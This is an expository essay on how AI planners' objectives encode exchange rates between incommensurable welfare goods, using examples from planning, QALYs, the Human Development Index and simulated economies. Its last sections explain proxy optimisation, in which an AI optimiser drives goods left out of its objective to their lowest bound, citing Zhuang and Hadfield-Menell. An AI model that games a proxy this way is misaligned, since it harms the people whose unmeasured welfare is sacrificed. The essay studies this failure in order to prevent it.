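# Choosing and constraining objectives for AI planning when welfare goods are incommensurable

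## What a planner needs from its objective

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses computers to choose a course of action in advance. Someone describes the situation, the available actions and their effects, and states an objective. A program called a planner then searches for a course of action that meets the objective or scores best on it. Engineers have built planners for logistics, manufacturing and spacecraft. Mathematicians and economists have used closely related methods to allocate a factory's machines or a whole country's resources.

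Many plans affect people's welfare, so the planner's objective has to represent welfare goods, the things that make lives go better, such as health, housing, independence or liberty. Some philosophers hold that these goods are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure or exchange rate correctly settles every trade between them. If they are right, a planner whose objective gives each plan a single score will apply exchange rates that nobody can defend as the correct ones.

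### States, actions and goals

In classical planning, the simplest kind, the planner starts with full knowledge of the situation and every action has one certain outcome. *Admissible Heuristics for Multi-Objective Planning* (Geißer, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition. A state is the set of facts that hold at some moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. A goal is a set of facts to bring about. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every fact in the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes.

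*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that must take a package from Paris to London. Driving there deletes the fact that the truck is in Paris and adds the fact that it is in London. The planner works out which states each action leads to, then which states follow from those, until it reaches one that contains the goal. The resulting plan is to load, drive and unload. This is trivial with one truck, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, and much planning research therefore tries to avoid most of the search.

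A goal sorts outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) concludes that this reveals rather little about the preferences of the person who set the goal. A goal gives no basis for choosing among plans that all achieve it, or for choosing a plan when none can achieve it. The paper's example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it got and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse than many without bananas, so the goal "has bananas" cannot mean that the monkey prefers every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them.

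Wellman and Doyle therefore define a goal as a proposition whose being true is at least as good as its being false when every other attribute of the outcome is held fixed. Under this definition, goals depend somewhat on how one lists the attributes. Someone who likes wearing a raincoat only when it rains, and dislikes it otherwise, has no goal about wearing raincoats, though they may well have the goal of being dry. When there are several goals, one outcome ranks at least as high as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and the two are alike in all remaining respects. If one plan achieves only the first of two goals and another achieves only the second, the goals alone do not determine how the plans rank. To choose between them, someone has to specify how strongly they care about each goal and how the goals interact.

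Wellman and Doyle assume that a complete preference order underlies the goals, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. On that assumption, the gaps are only in the description, and asking the right person more questions would fill them. Anyone who thinks that welfare goods are incommensurable has to doubt that such an order exists, or at least that any one complete order is correct, so the gaps might remain even after everyone had answered every question.

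Planners still use goals because goals make the search easier. A goal fixes some features of the outcome, which shrinks the problem, and provides an easy test for when to stop.

### Costs, rewards and prices

Classical planning usually assigns each action a cost and looks for the plan that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) describe the language they designed for the 2002 International Planning Competition. It includes an optional "plan metric", an expression for the planner to minimise or maximise, such as total energy used. They note that the same starting point and goal can have entirely different best plans under different metrics. For example, a truck's best route may depend on whether it must save fuel or time.

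Koenig, Muise and Sanner observe in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that, in practice, the cost often tracks one scarce resource such as time or energy. This works reasonably well for a delivery firm. A care authority that took the same approach might minimise spending subject to the goal that every applicant gets an assessment, and then nothing else about the applicants' lives would affect which plan the planner chose.

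Planning under uncertainty uses rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, illustrate with an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise stay where it is. The model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function R attaches a number to each state, and a cost function C attaches a number to each action in each state. Over a fixed number of steps T, the value of a history h (the run of states s and actions a that actually occurs) is the total reward minus the total cost:

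V(h) = [R(s0) − C(s0, a0)] + [R(s1) − C(s1, a1)] + … + R(sT)

One history ranks above another exactly when its V is larger. Nobody knows beforehand which history will occur, so the planner averages V over the possible histories, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest average. Classical planning is the special case in which every action has its intended effect, the only reward is for reaching the goal, and actions carry penalties.

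The robot does several different things, and the reward has to put them all on one scale. Suppose a designer awards 3 points for a delivered coffee and 1 point for each step on a five-level scale of tidiness. Other things equal, the robot will let the laboratory become two steps less tidy to deliver a coffee, but not four. The reward sets this exchange rate, though the designer may never have thought about it. The designer must also choose how to weigh later rewards against earlier ones. For tasks with no fixed end, the usual formula shrinks rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay, and Koenig and colleagues remark that people often do this purely for mathematical convenience. In a plan that affects welfare, the same factor would make a year of life gained later count for less than one gained now.

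Linear programming is the third way planners use an objective, and the oldest in production planning. It maximizes a weighted total subject to limits on other weighted totals. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed it in the 1930s after a plywood trust asked for help dividing work among its machines. His 1939 report, translated into English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), begins with a workshop that makes an item out of two parts. The workshop has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. In a day, a milling machine can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and the automatic lathe 30 or 80. If every machine splits its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the workshop finishes 77 items. If the turret lathes make only the first part, the automatic lathe makes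 only the second, and the milling machines make both to even up the numbers, it finishes 86 at no extra expense.

In the general version, the unknowns are the fractions of the day that each machine spends on each part. No fraction may be negative, each machine's fractions must add up to 1, and the shop must make the same number of every part. The planner looks for the fractions that maximize this number. A limit on electricity adds the constraint that the total used must not exceed a set amount. In general, as Koenig and colleagues put it, constraints determine which solutions are feasible and the objective determines how good the feasible ones are.

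Each item made in this workshop needs one first part and one second part, so nobody has to decide what one part is worth in terms of the other. That question comes up when the factory makes two different products. If the state plan fixes the proportions between them, Kantorovich can still maximise the number of complete assortments. Otherwise, he maximises az + by, where z and y are the quantities of the two products and a and b are their values in rubles. Either way, the ratio between the products comes from outside the calculation, from the plan or from a price list.

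The calculation does yield prices of its own, which economists now call shadow prices. A manager can use them to see how much more output another hour on the lathe would bring. But a manager can't use them to choose the objective, because they depend on it. Different values for a and b would generally give different shadow prices.

In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) acknowledged that models described industrial production better than demand and consumers' preferences, and that the wish to produce what is best for consumers "complicates the correct choice of objective function". He suggested that one could look for states that nobody can improve all round, compromise among a few criteria, or leave the consumers' side to the traditional expert methods. But he added that "too many 'can' mean that the problem is very far from solution".

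When researchers test planners of this sort, they still tend to reduce the results to one score. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reviews a simulated economy whose evaluator combines eleven components into one welfare loss, including unmet essential demand, inequality between groups, rights violations and administrative cost. The planner has a lower loss than the simulated markets, but Fernández Salguero warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, partly because the code fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so that component can never raise its loss.

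Language models can now plan too. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 formally described tasks, while the best specialised planner solved 234. Any valid plan counted as a solution, however, and specialised planners are still clearly better at finding the best plan. People usually give language models their objectives in words, and developers train the models with rewards learned from human judgements, so the objective's exchange rates between goods may not be written down anywhere.

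### Why one number per plan

A planner handles a large search by discarding most candidate plans before completing them. Suppose two partial plans lead to the same state, one at a cost of 8 and the other at a cost of 11. The best way to finish from that state adds the same cost to both, so the planner drops the second plan permanently. This shortcut relies on being able to add costs and compare any two of them, which numerical costs allow. Their ordering is also transitive (if x is below y and y is below z, then x is below z), so the planner can keep only the best plan found so far for each state and compare each new one with it.

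The shortcut mostly fails with two measures. Geißer and colleagues describe a project in which a person can spend time doing each task or pay someone else to do it. If one partial plan uses 3 hours and £500 and another uses 5 hours and £300, the planner has to keep both. It may discard a plan only if another plan dominates it, meaning the other plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

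The number of undominated plans can grow very quickly. Suppose ten tasks need 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 hours, and handing over a task costs £1 for each hour it takes. There are 1,024 ways to divide the work, and none dominates any other, because every hour saved costs exactly £1. If someone then declares that an hour is worth £2, the only plan left is to hand over every task.

When outcomes are uncertain, a planner needs more than a ranking of them. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of a good result and a 10% chance of a bad one. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much worse the bad result is, because the planner compares actions by their average value.

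A sum of rewards for individual states cannot express a limit on waiting time unless each state also records how long the wait has been, which gives the planner many more states to search. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a requirement that mail should not sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. A rule that no one should wait more than a month for a carer would have the same problem.

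Planning research has relied on a single score largely for good computational reasons, but those reasons are not evidence that the things scored have a common measure. Koenig and colleagues, who want the field to work on more realistic objectives, say that designing a reward that balances competing criteria is among the hardest tasks for people who use planning models to support decisions.

### Welfare goods and the care authority's plans

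A program has no direct access to health or independence, so it works with proxy measures, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of a good they cannot measure directly or completely. Suppose a care authority's planner scores each plan on two proxies. The first is life-years gained, the total years of life a plan adds for everyone it affects. This is a proxy for health, but it leaves out pain. The second is the number of people able to stay in their own homes. This is a proxy for independence, but it counts someone who never gets out the same as someone who does. Suppose also that both figures are accurate and that the authority can afford any one of four plans.

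| Plan | Life-years gained | People able to stay in their own homes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 100 |
| D | 45 | 45 |

B dominates D because it is higher on both measures. Dominance does not rank the other five pairs, because in each pair one plan gains more life-years and the other keeps more people at home. A+, a slightly improved version of A, would gain 101 life-years and keep the same 10 people at home. A+ dominates A, but dominance does not rank it against B, C or D.

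A planner given only goals could get even the one easy comparison wrong. If the authority asked for at least 40 life-years and at least 40 people at home, B and D would both pass, and a planner that accepts any valid plan might return D even though B is better.

One of A and C may be better, though nobody has yet worked out which, or they may be exactly equally good. If neither is better and they are not exactly equal, they are incomparable options. An authority that leaves A and C unranked, without treating them as equal, has incomplete preferences. Some authors call incomparable options "incommensurable" or "on a par". It helps to keep "incommensurable" for goods and "incomparable" for options, because incommensurable goods do not make every pair of options incomparable. Even if health and independence have no correct exchange rate, B is still better than D when only these two goods are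 at stake.

An objective function cannot leave two plans unranked in this way. Either it scores A or C higher and the planner ranks that plan first, or it scores them equally and the planner may return either, just as it would if they really were equally good.

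## How welfare is turned into numbers

Before the care authority's planner can compare plans A and C, someone has to turn health and independence into a score. They have to choose which goods count, choose an indicator for each, put each indicator on a scale, and combine the results into one number.

Each step in turning welfare into numbers discards information about people's lives. The authority chose to count health and independence, so a plan loses no points for leaving people lonely. Its indicator of health, life-years, doesn't measure pain. A scale has a bottom, a top and a rule for how much each level in between counts, and the planner can't distinguish between two people who are given the same number. Once the indicators are combined, the score no longer shows which good a plan provided, since a high score may come from long lives in institutions or from shorter lives at home.

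Economic theory gives some guidance on choosing an index's components and weights. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) points out that gross domestic product adds up goods at their market prices, and that economists have long argued about when those prices are the right weights. He contrasts this with what he calls mashup indices, whose makers can choose the components and weights more or less freely. One of his examples is *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the world's best countries, which put Finland first, though he could not work out what being the best country was supposed to mean.

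Some of these indices are used to allocate money. Ravallion describes one that the World Bank used to divide its cheap loans among poor countries. It gave ratings of governance a weight of 0.68 and the average of three other groups of ratings (economic management, structural policies and social inclusion) a weight of 0.24, or 0.08 each. The remaining weight was for the performance of the Bank's existing projects in the country. One extra point for governance therefore counted as much as 8.5 extra points for social inclusion.

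### Money values

Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common scale. If a plan provides amounts q1, q2 and so on of several goods, and p1, p2 and so on are their values in money, then:

net benefit = p1q1 + p2q2 + … − cost

For goods with a market, analysts can start from the price. Nobody sells extra years of life, so analysts estimate what people would pay for them, using surveys or behaviour such as the extra wages people accept for dangerous work. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay £200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay £2 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call the £2 million the value of a statistical life. It adds up what many people would pay to remove a small risk, and it doesn't mean that anyone would accept £2 million in return for certain death.

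Suppose the care authority values a life-year at £30,000 and a person able to stay at home at £20,000. Plan A (100 life-years, 10 people at home) is then worth £3.2 million and plan C (10 life-years, 100 people at home) is worth £2.3 million. The plans cost the same, so the choice between them depends on the prices. If the two prices were swapped, plan A would be worth £2.3 million and plan C £3.2 million.

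How much people will pay also depends on how much they have. A person earning £20,000 might pay £100 for a small reduction in risk, and a person earning £80,000 might pay £400 for the same reduction. A plain sum would then count the richer person's safety as four times as valuable. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson develop equity weights that adjust for the fact that an extra pound matters less to people who have more. The weights can also give additional priority to the worse off. If a pound matters four times as much to the poorer person, the two payments count equally after weighting. Someone still has to choose how strong the weights should be, and the more general objections to pricing such goods at all still apply.

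### Quality-adjusted life-years

Health economists mostly use a scale of their own, the quality-adjusted life-year or QALY. Each state of health gets a quality q between 0 and 1, where 1 is full health. The number of years t spent in each state is multiplied by its quality, and the results are added up:

QALYs = q1t1 + q2t2 + …

Ten years at quality 0.5 count as five QALYs, the same as five years in full health. An operation that raises someone's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years adds three QALYs. If it costs £60,000, that is £20,000 per QALY, which a health service can compare with the figure for other treatments or with the most it is willing to pay per QALY.

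The qualities usually come from surveys about how people compare states of health. Herlitz (2025) notes in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* that the answers depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part.

The sum leaves out who gets the benefit, so one extra healthy year for each of ten people counts the same as ten extra healthy years for one person. The formula also has the awkward result that extending someone's life counts for less if they have a lasting disability or illness. Ten more years for someone whose quality stays at 0.5 count as five QALYs, and ten more years for someone in full health count as ten, so saving the disabled person appears to do half as much good.

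Goods other than health count only if they affect the quality score. Suppose staying at home makes people freer without making them healthier. Keeping 100 people at home then adds nothing to the score of the care authority's plan C, and if the extra years are of equal quality under both plans, plan A scores ten times as high as plan C.

### Health benefits without an exact exchange rate

Even within health, Herlitz doubts that one number can represent every benefit correctly, because pain is very different from the loss of life, and depression from migraine. He calls two benefits "incommensurable in value" when nobody can determine that either is better or that they are exactly equal. This is close to incomparability, though Herlitz leaves open whether the cause is a real gap in the ranking, vagueness or something else.

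His argument starts with enough headaches that curing them all is neither better nor worse than saving one life. If QALYs measure both benefits correctly, the two must be exactly equal, so curing the headaches and gaining one dollar would be better than saving the life. If the extra dollar wouldn't make it better, the two benefits weren't exactly equal.

The argument works for any pair of benefits where neither kind always takes priority over the other, and Herlitz thinks there are many such pairs. It therefore still applies even if, as some people will reply, no number of headaches could outweigh a life. Herlitz also applies the argument to fairness. Suppose one policy produces more health in total, another shares it more equally, and neither is better overall. It would be surprising if every such pair of policies were so exactly balanced that a tiny improvement to either would make it the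 better one.

Herlitz considers two responses. The first is to report benefits as a vector, a list with one number for each kind of benefit. In his example, technology P extends life by 10 years and raises quality by 0.2 for 8 years (1.6 in total). Technology Q extends life by 8 years and raises quality by 0.5 for 8 years (4 in total). Q provides 12 QALYs and P provides 11.6. As vectors, P is (1.6, 10) and Q is (4, 8), so neither dominates. The health service could still reject a version of Q that extended life by only 7 years. It could also set a standard that treatments can meet in more than one way, such as one extra year of life or 1.5 units of improved quality for every $30,000.

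A series of individually reasonable choices can be unreasonable as a whole, which Herlitz calls value leakage. Suppose one committee chooses between treatments x and y, and another chooses between x+ and y, where x+ is the same as x but $10 cheaper. If y is incomparable with both x and x+, the first committee may choose x and the second may choose y. Had they chosen y and x+ instead, they would have had the same treatments for $10 less. After a thousand such pairs of choices, they would have wasted $10,000. Herlitz adds that when the analysis permits several options, the choice between them has to be made on some other basis, which might be prejudice.

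A planner that chose for both committees at once could avoid the leak, because it would compare whole packages and see that one dominated the other. Herlitz describes the problem as partly one of coordination. Joint planning helps less when an authority decides over several years and doesn't know which options will come up later.

The second response is to keep a single number and accept that it is partly arbitrary. The health service would choose one complete ranking that agrees with every comparison that holds, such as paraplegia being worse than a headache. This prevents value leakage and lets analysts keep their usual methods. But suppose treatment A is better than B, and C is incomparable with both. One acceptable ranking puts C first and another puts it last, and the facts about health don't favour either. Patients who need C could then lose their treatment because of a choice the health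 service made for convenience.

Herlitz finds neither response very appealing. He also thinks the error in the single number differs from ordinary measurement error. Better surveys can improve the quality scores, but no survey can make a complete ranking match values that are only partly ranked. An authority could make its choice less arbitrary by publishing the rankings it considered and explaining why it chose one, though it would still owe the patients who need C a reason.

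### The Human Development Index

Composite indices combine measures that have no shared unit, such as years of life and dollars. The best known is the Human Development Index, or HDI, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It covers life expectancy, education and income. The UNDP converts each of these into a score between 0 and 1, and since 2010 it has combined them with a geometric mean:

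HDI = (life × education × income)^(1/3)

The UNDP's Human Development Index is the geometric mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 gets the cube root of their product, 0.216, which is 0.6. Before 2010, the UNDP used the ordinary average, which would give 0.633. The geometric mean is lower when scores are uneven, and the UNDP adopted it so that a high score on one component would no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

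The life score is a country's life expectancy minus 20, divided by the maximum minus 20. The income score uses logarithms so that an extra dollar counts for more where people are poor. It compares the logarithm of average income with the logarithms of a minimum and a maximum, which *New HDI 2010* gives as $163 and $108,211.

Nobody at the UNDP had to decide how many dollars a year of life was worth, but the formula implies an answer. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy, leaving the index unchanged. If Y is average income and L is life expectancy, the formula for the 2010 index works out as:

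value of a year = Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

The maximum values and the education score cancel out. The table compares Ravallion's results with a new calculation from the figures in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2010).

| Country | Life expectancy (years) | Income per person | Value of a year, Ravallion | Value of a year, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 47.0 | $176 | $0.51 | $0.50 |
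| Liberia | 59.1 | $320 | $5.51 | $5.52 |
| Qatar | 76.0 | $79,426 | $8,800 | $8,778 |

Ravallion's figures are sound. They value a year of life over 17,000 times as highly in Qatar as in Zimbabwe, although average income is only about 450 times as high. The UNDP rounds incomes to the nearest dollar, which alone could put the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe anywhere between $0.48 and $0.52.

Zimbabwe's figure is low because its income was barely above the $163 minimum, which made its income score about 0.01. Its life expectancy was 27 years above the minimum of 20, so losing one year would cut its life score by about 3.7%. Because the income score was so small, another 50 cents would raise it by about 3.7%, and because the index multiplies the two scores, that would roughly offset the lost year. Ravallion acknowledges that Zimbabwe is an extreme case, but Liberia's figure was still only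 1.7% of its average income, compared with roughly 10% in rich countries.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the index for the UNDP. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez held that such trade-offs were irrelevant to the HDI and even incorrect to calculate. Ravallion replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for letting one component substitute perfectly for another, which is a criticism of its trade-offs.

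Ravallion's argument is the stronger one. Someone who only wants a rough ranking of countries might reasonably ignore the exchange rate, but a planner that maximised the index would act on it. In Zimbabwe, it would have accepted a policy that shortened the average life by a year if that policy raised average income by 52 cents. A less extreme version can happen without a planner, since a poor country's HDI could still rise with a little economic growth even if its health system collapsed.

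Choosing a replacement for the formula is harder. Ravallion proposed an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a reply in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Another approach is to find out what trade-offs people would make. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries about trading length of life against poverty.

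The current HDI still uses a geometric mean. Our World in Data gives its income limits as $100 and $75,000 at 2021 prices. With these limits, a year of life would be worth about $42 in a country with an average income of $800 and a life expectancy of 60, and about $8,300 in a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income just below the maximum. The gap is far smaller than in 2010, but the formula still implies that a year of life is worth about 200 times as much in the richer country.

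### Life satisfaction

Another approach is to let people do the combining themselves. A survey asks them how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. An analyst can then multiply each change in satisfaction by the number of years it lasts and add up the results:

benefit = (change in satisfaction × years), summed over everyone affected

If help at home raises someone's satisfaction from 5 to 6 for five years, the benefit is one point times five years, or 5. Nobody has to list the goods that matter or put a price on independence, because people take account of whatever matters to them when they rate their satisfaction.

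People may not all use a life-satisfaction scale in the same way. One person's 6 may describe a better life than another person's 7, and moving from 3 to 4 may matter more than moving from 7 to 8. People also get used to their circumstances, so someone who moved into an institution years ago may report the same satisfaction as before, and it is hard to know whether they have lost little or have stopped expecting more. A person can also value their liberty without being any more satisfied because of it.

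People who have died can't report their satisfaction, so an analyst scoring plans that extend lives also has to choose a neutral level, the satisfaction at which another year of life adds nothing. Suppose everyone who gains life-years has a satisfaction of 7, and everyone who stays at home gains 1 point for five years. With a neutral level of 0, each life-year counts as 7, so plan A scores 750 and plan C scores 570. With a neutral level of 3, each life-year counts as 4, so plan A scores 450 and plan C scores 540. The two plans tie at a neutral level of 2. The survey answers are the same in every case, so the analyst has to justify the neutral level some other way.

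### Objectives written for AI systems

Researchers who build AI planners for whole economies have made similar choices. An early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, published in 2022. In their simulation, workers gather materials, trade them and build houses to earn coins, while an AI planner sets the taxes. The workers learn how to do well under the taxes, and the planner learns which taxes lead to the best score. One of the scores they used was:

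score = productivity × equality

Productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and ranges from 0 when one worker holds all the coins to 1 when every worker holds the same number. The team reported that the taxes the planner learned balanced productivity and equality better than the alternatives they tested, including a formula from tax theory.

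Multiplying productivity by equality implies quite specific exchange rates, though it looks like an even-handed compromise. Suppose four workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. Productivity is 100 and equality is two thirds, so the score is about 67. If the richest worker goes from 40 coins to 140, productivity doubles to 200 but equality halves to one third, so the score is still about 67. With four workers, an extra coin for the poorest raises the score by 2, as long as the workers stay in the same order. A coin for the next poorest raises it by 4/3, a coin for the third by 2/3, and a coin for the richest by nothing. Some people would defend those weights, but they are hard to see in the phrase "productivity times equality".

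The score depends only on coins, so it also leaves out how hard anyone works. The simulated workers dislike labour, but the planner gains nothing by leaving them more time to rest. The team also tested an objective based on the workers' own utility, which accounts for their effort.

The simulated economy that Fernández Salguero reviews in a single-author preprint of June 2026 has a much longer list of goods. The planner competes with an ordinary market and with a "meta-market", which is a market with extra hedging and smoother prices. The planner follows fixed rules and does not search for the best score. A separate part of the program, the judge, then gives each system a loss, where lower is better:

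loss = w1c1 + w2c2 + … + w11c11

The eleven components c are unmet demand for essential goods, total unmet demand, inequality between groups, poor quality, corruption, rights violations, logistics failures, lack of innovation, environmental damage, price volatility and administrative cost. Total unmet demand includes essential goods, so a food shortage would count twice.

The weights w add up to 1. Fernández Salguero does not defend any one set, and the program draws 25 at random. To make sure essential goods and rights always matter, it raises their weights to at least 0.12 each. It then divides all the weights by their new total so that they add up to 1 again, which can push those two back below 0.12. Suppose a draw gives essential goods 0.07 and rights 0.02. Raising both to 0.12 brings the total to 1.15, and dividing by 1.15 leaves each at about 0.104. If both started at almost zero, each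 would end up at about 0.097. To keep a minimum of 0.12, the program would have to set those two weights first and share out what was left.

In the ten main test economies, the planner's average loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.2679 for the meta-market and 0.3072 for the ordinary market. The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and with every set of weights. Apart from the fixed zero for the planner's rights violations, Fernández Salguero gives several reasons why this doesn't show that planning works better than markets:

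- The planner knows which industries need one another's products and uses this to set output. The simulated firms don't use this information.
- The program assigns 140 firms to 150 industries at random, and new firms cannot enter. In a typical economy, 61 industries had no firm at all, while the planner set a target for every industry.
- The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand. This directly reduces one of the losses that the judge measures, and neither market has a similar rule.
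- The economies are synthetic, and nobody has fitted them to data from a real country.

Some of the simplifications help the markets. For example, firms can produce goods without buying materials, and the program adds some supply that nobody has to pay for. Fernández Salguero still judges that the design strongly favours the planner overall.

The planner wins with all 25 sets of weights, but this tests only how the judge combines the components. If the program has fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, no choice of weights can reveal whether it violates rights. Random weights also can't correct for differences in the components' scales. As Fernández Salguero notes, nothing establishes that one unit of corruption is as bad as one unit of price volatility, and a component that varies widely will affect the result more than one that barely changes.

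Even an accurate measure of rights violations might not have changed the winner. If the measure ran from 0 to 1 and had a weight of 0.104, the worst possible record would add 0.104 to the planner's loss, which is less than the planner's average lead of 0.166 over the meta-market. Fernández Salguero points out that, in general, a weighted sum lets large enough gains in output make up for violations of rights, and suggests that the judge should perhaps reject any outcome that violates them before comparing the rest.

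## What happens to unmeasured goods when one measure is optimised

A weighted sum lowers a plan's score for a loss in any good it includes. If an objective leaves a good out, a plan can eliminate that good without losing points. If providing the good also uses money or staff that could raise the score elsewhere, plans that provide less of it will tend to score higher.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Waiting times may be a fair guide to how well a hospital is run until people's jobs depend on them. Managers may then shorten the waits by neglecting other patients or altering the records, and a short wait no longer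 indicates a well-run hospital.

Altering the records makes the measure inaccurate, but neglecting patients whose waits aren't counted does not, because the patients whose waits are counted really are seen sooner. A planner can therefore harm the uncounted patients even when the data are perfect and nobody is dishonest.

### Splitting a budget between two goods

Suppose the care authority has 100 units of money. It spends h on health and i on independence, so h + i = 100, and true welfare is:

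U = √h + √i

Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on a good adds less than the one before. The authority can measure its effect on health but not on independence, so its proxy counts only h. The authority starts at h = 20 and moves money a little at a time in whichever direction raises the proxy.

| Spending on health (the proxy) | Spending on independence | True utility |
|---|---|---|
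| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Moving money from independence to health raises utility at first because health starts with too little. At h = 20, one more unit for health adds about 0.11 to utility, and taking that unit from independence subtracts about 0.06. The gain and the loss are equal at h = 50, and every unit moved after that lowers utility. By h = 80, utility is back at its starting level. Moving the last unit out of independence lowers utility by 0.95, more than the total gain from moving the first 30.

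The proxy rises steadily from 20 to 100, so someone watching only the proxy couldn't tell where the turning point was. Someone who could observe true utility might also miss it, because utility varies by only about half a percent between h = 40 and h = 60.

Things improve at first only because the authority started by spending too little on health. Starting from h = 60, the same policy would do harm immediately. A planner that searches through complete plans would skip the early improvement, because it would compare every possible split by its value of h and go directly to h = 100. The authority benefits from the early improvement only if it pursues its objective gradually or stops before reaching the maximum.

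### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the objective mentions only J of them, with J < L. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. True utility U(s) rises with every attribute, and so does a function C(s) that represents resource use. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. In the budget example, C is h + i − 100. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

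Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that an AI system, which they call the robot, changes the world gradually, passes only through feasible states, and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value. They assume nothing else about the route it takes.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If the robot stopped while an unmentioned attribute was still above its lower bound, reducing that attribute slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a mentioned attribute would then raise the proxy. So the proxy was not at its maximum, and the robot would not have stopped there.

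Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this doesn't yet show that the final state is bad. If true welfare were 3h + i, spending everything on health would be best.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a website that ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best ranking provides 5 of each, for a total of 20. A ranking that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement provides about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

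### When the loss has no limit

In the budget example, utility never falls below 10, because the authority can't spend less than zero on independence. The second theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions under which utility can fall without limit.

One condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without running out of resources or falling below u. The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound, and how low depends on u.

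Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that makes this easier to see. Suppose x is happiness, y is beauty, true utility is x + y, and the resource limit is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best feasible state has about 3.32 each of happiness (x) and beauty (y), for a total utility of 6.64. A planner that maximises only x will reduce y as far as it can. If y can't go below 0, x and total utility both end at about 4.25. If y can fall to −10, x rises only to about 4.32, and total utility drops to about −5.7. If y can fall to −100, x is still about 4.32, and total utility is about −95.7. The planner gives up a lot of beauty for almost no extra happiness, because extra happiness always requires some resources and giving up beauty doesn't lower the proxy.

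Neth argues that the theorem nevertheless does not identify when proxies do harm. With y bounded at 0, a planner raises total utility from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 units of each good, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if it starts with 3 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The condition is also too strict because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, and optimising a proxy can make things worse even if there is a limit to how bad they can get.

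Many welfare goods have such a limit. The number of people the care authority keeps in their own homes can't fall below zero, so the loss of independence is limited. That isn't very reassuring, because at the limit nobody stays at home.

### What the remedies require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid the damage. One is to have the objective cover the whole state, even if it only requires every attribute outside the proxy to stay unchanged. The designer can then define the proxy so that every gain in it is an equal gain in true utility.

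This remedy rules out good changes as well as bad ones. When the care authority spends 20 on health and 80 on independence, its whole budget is in use. If independence has to stay at 80, health can't rise, even though moving 30 units from independence to health would improve welfare. The planner could help only if some of the budget were unspent. It is also hard to build a system that leaves many attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

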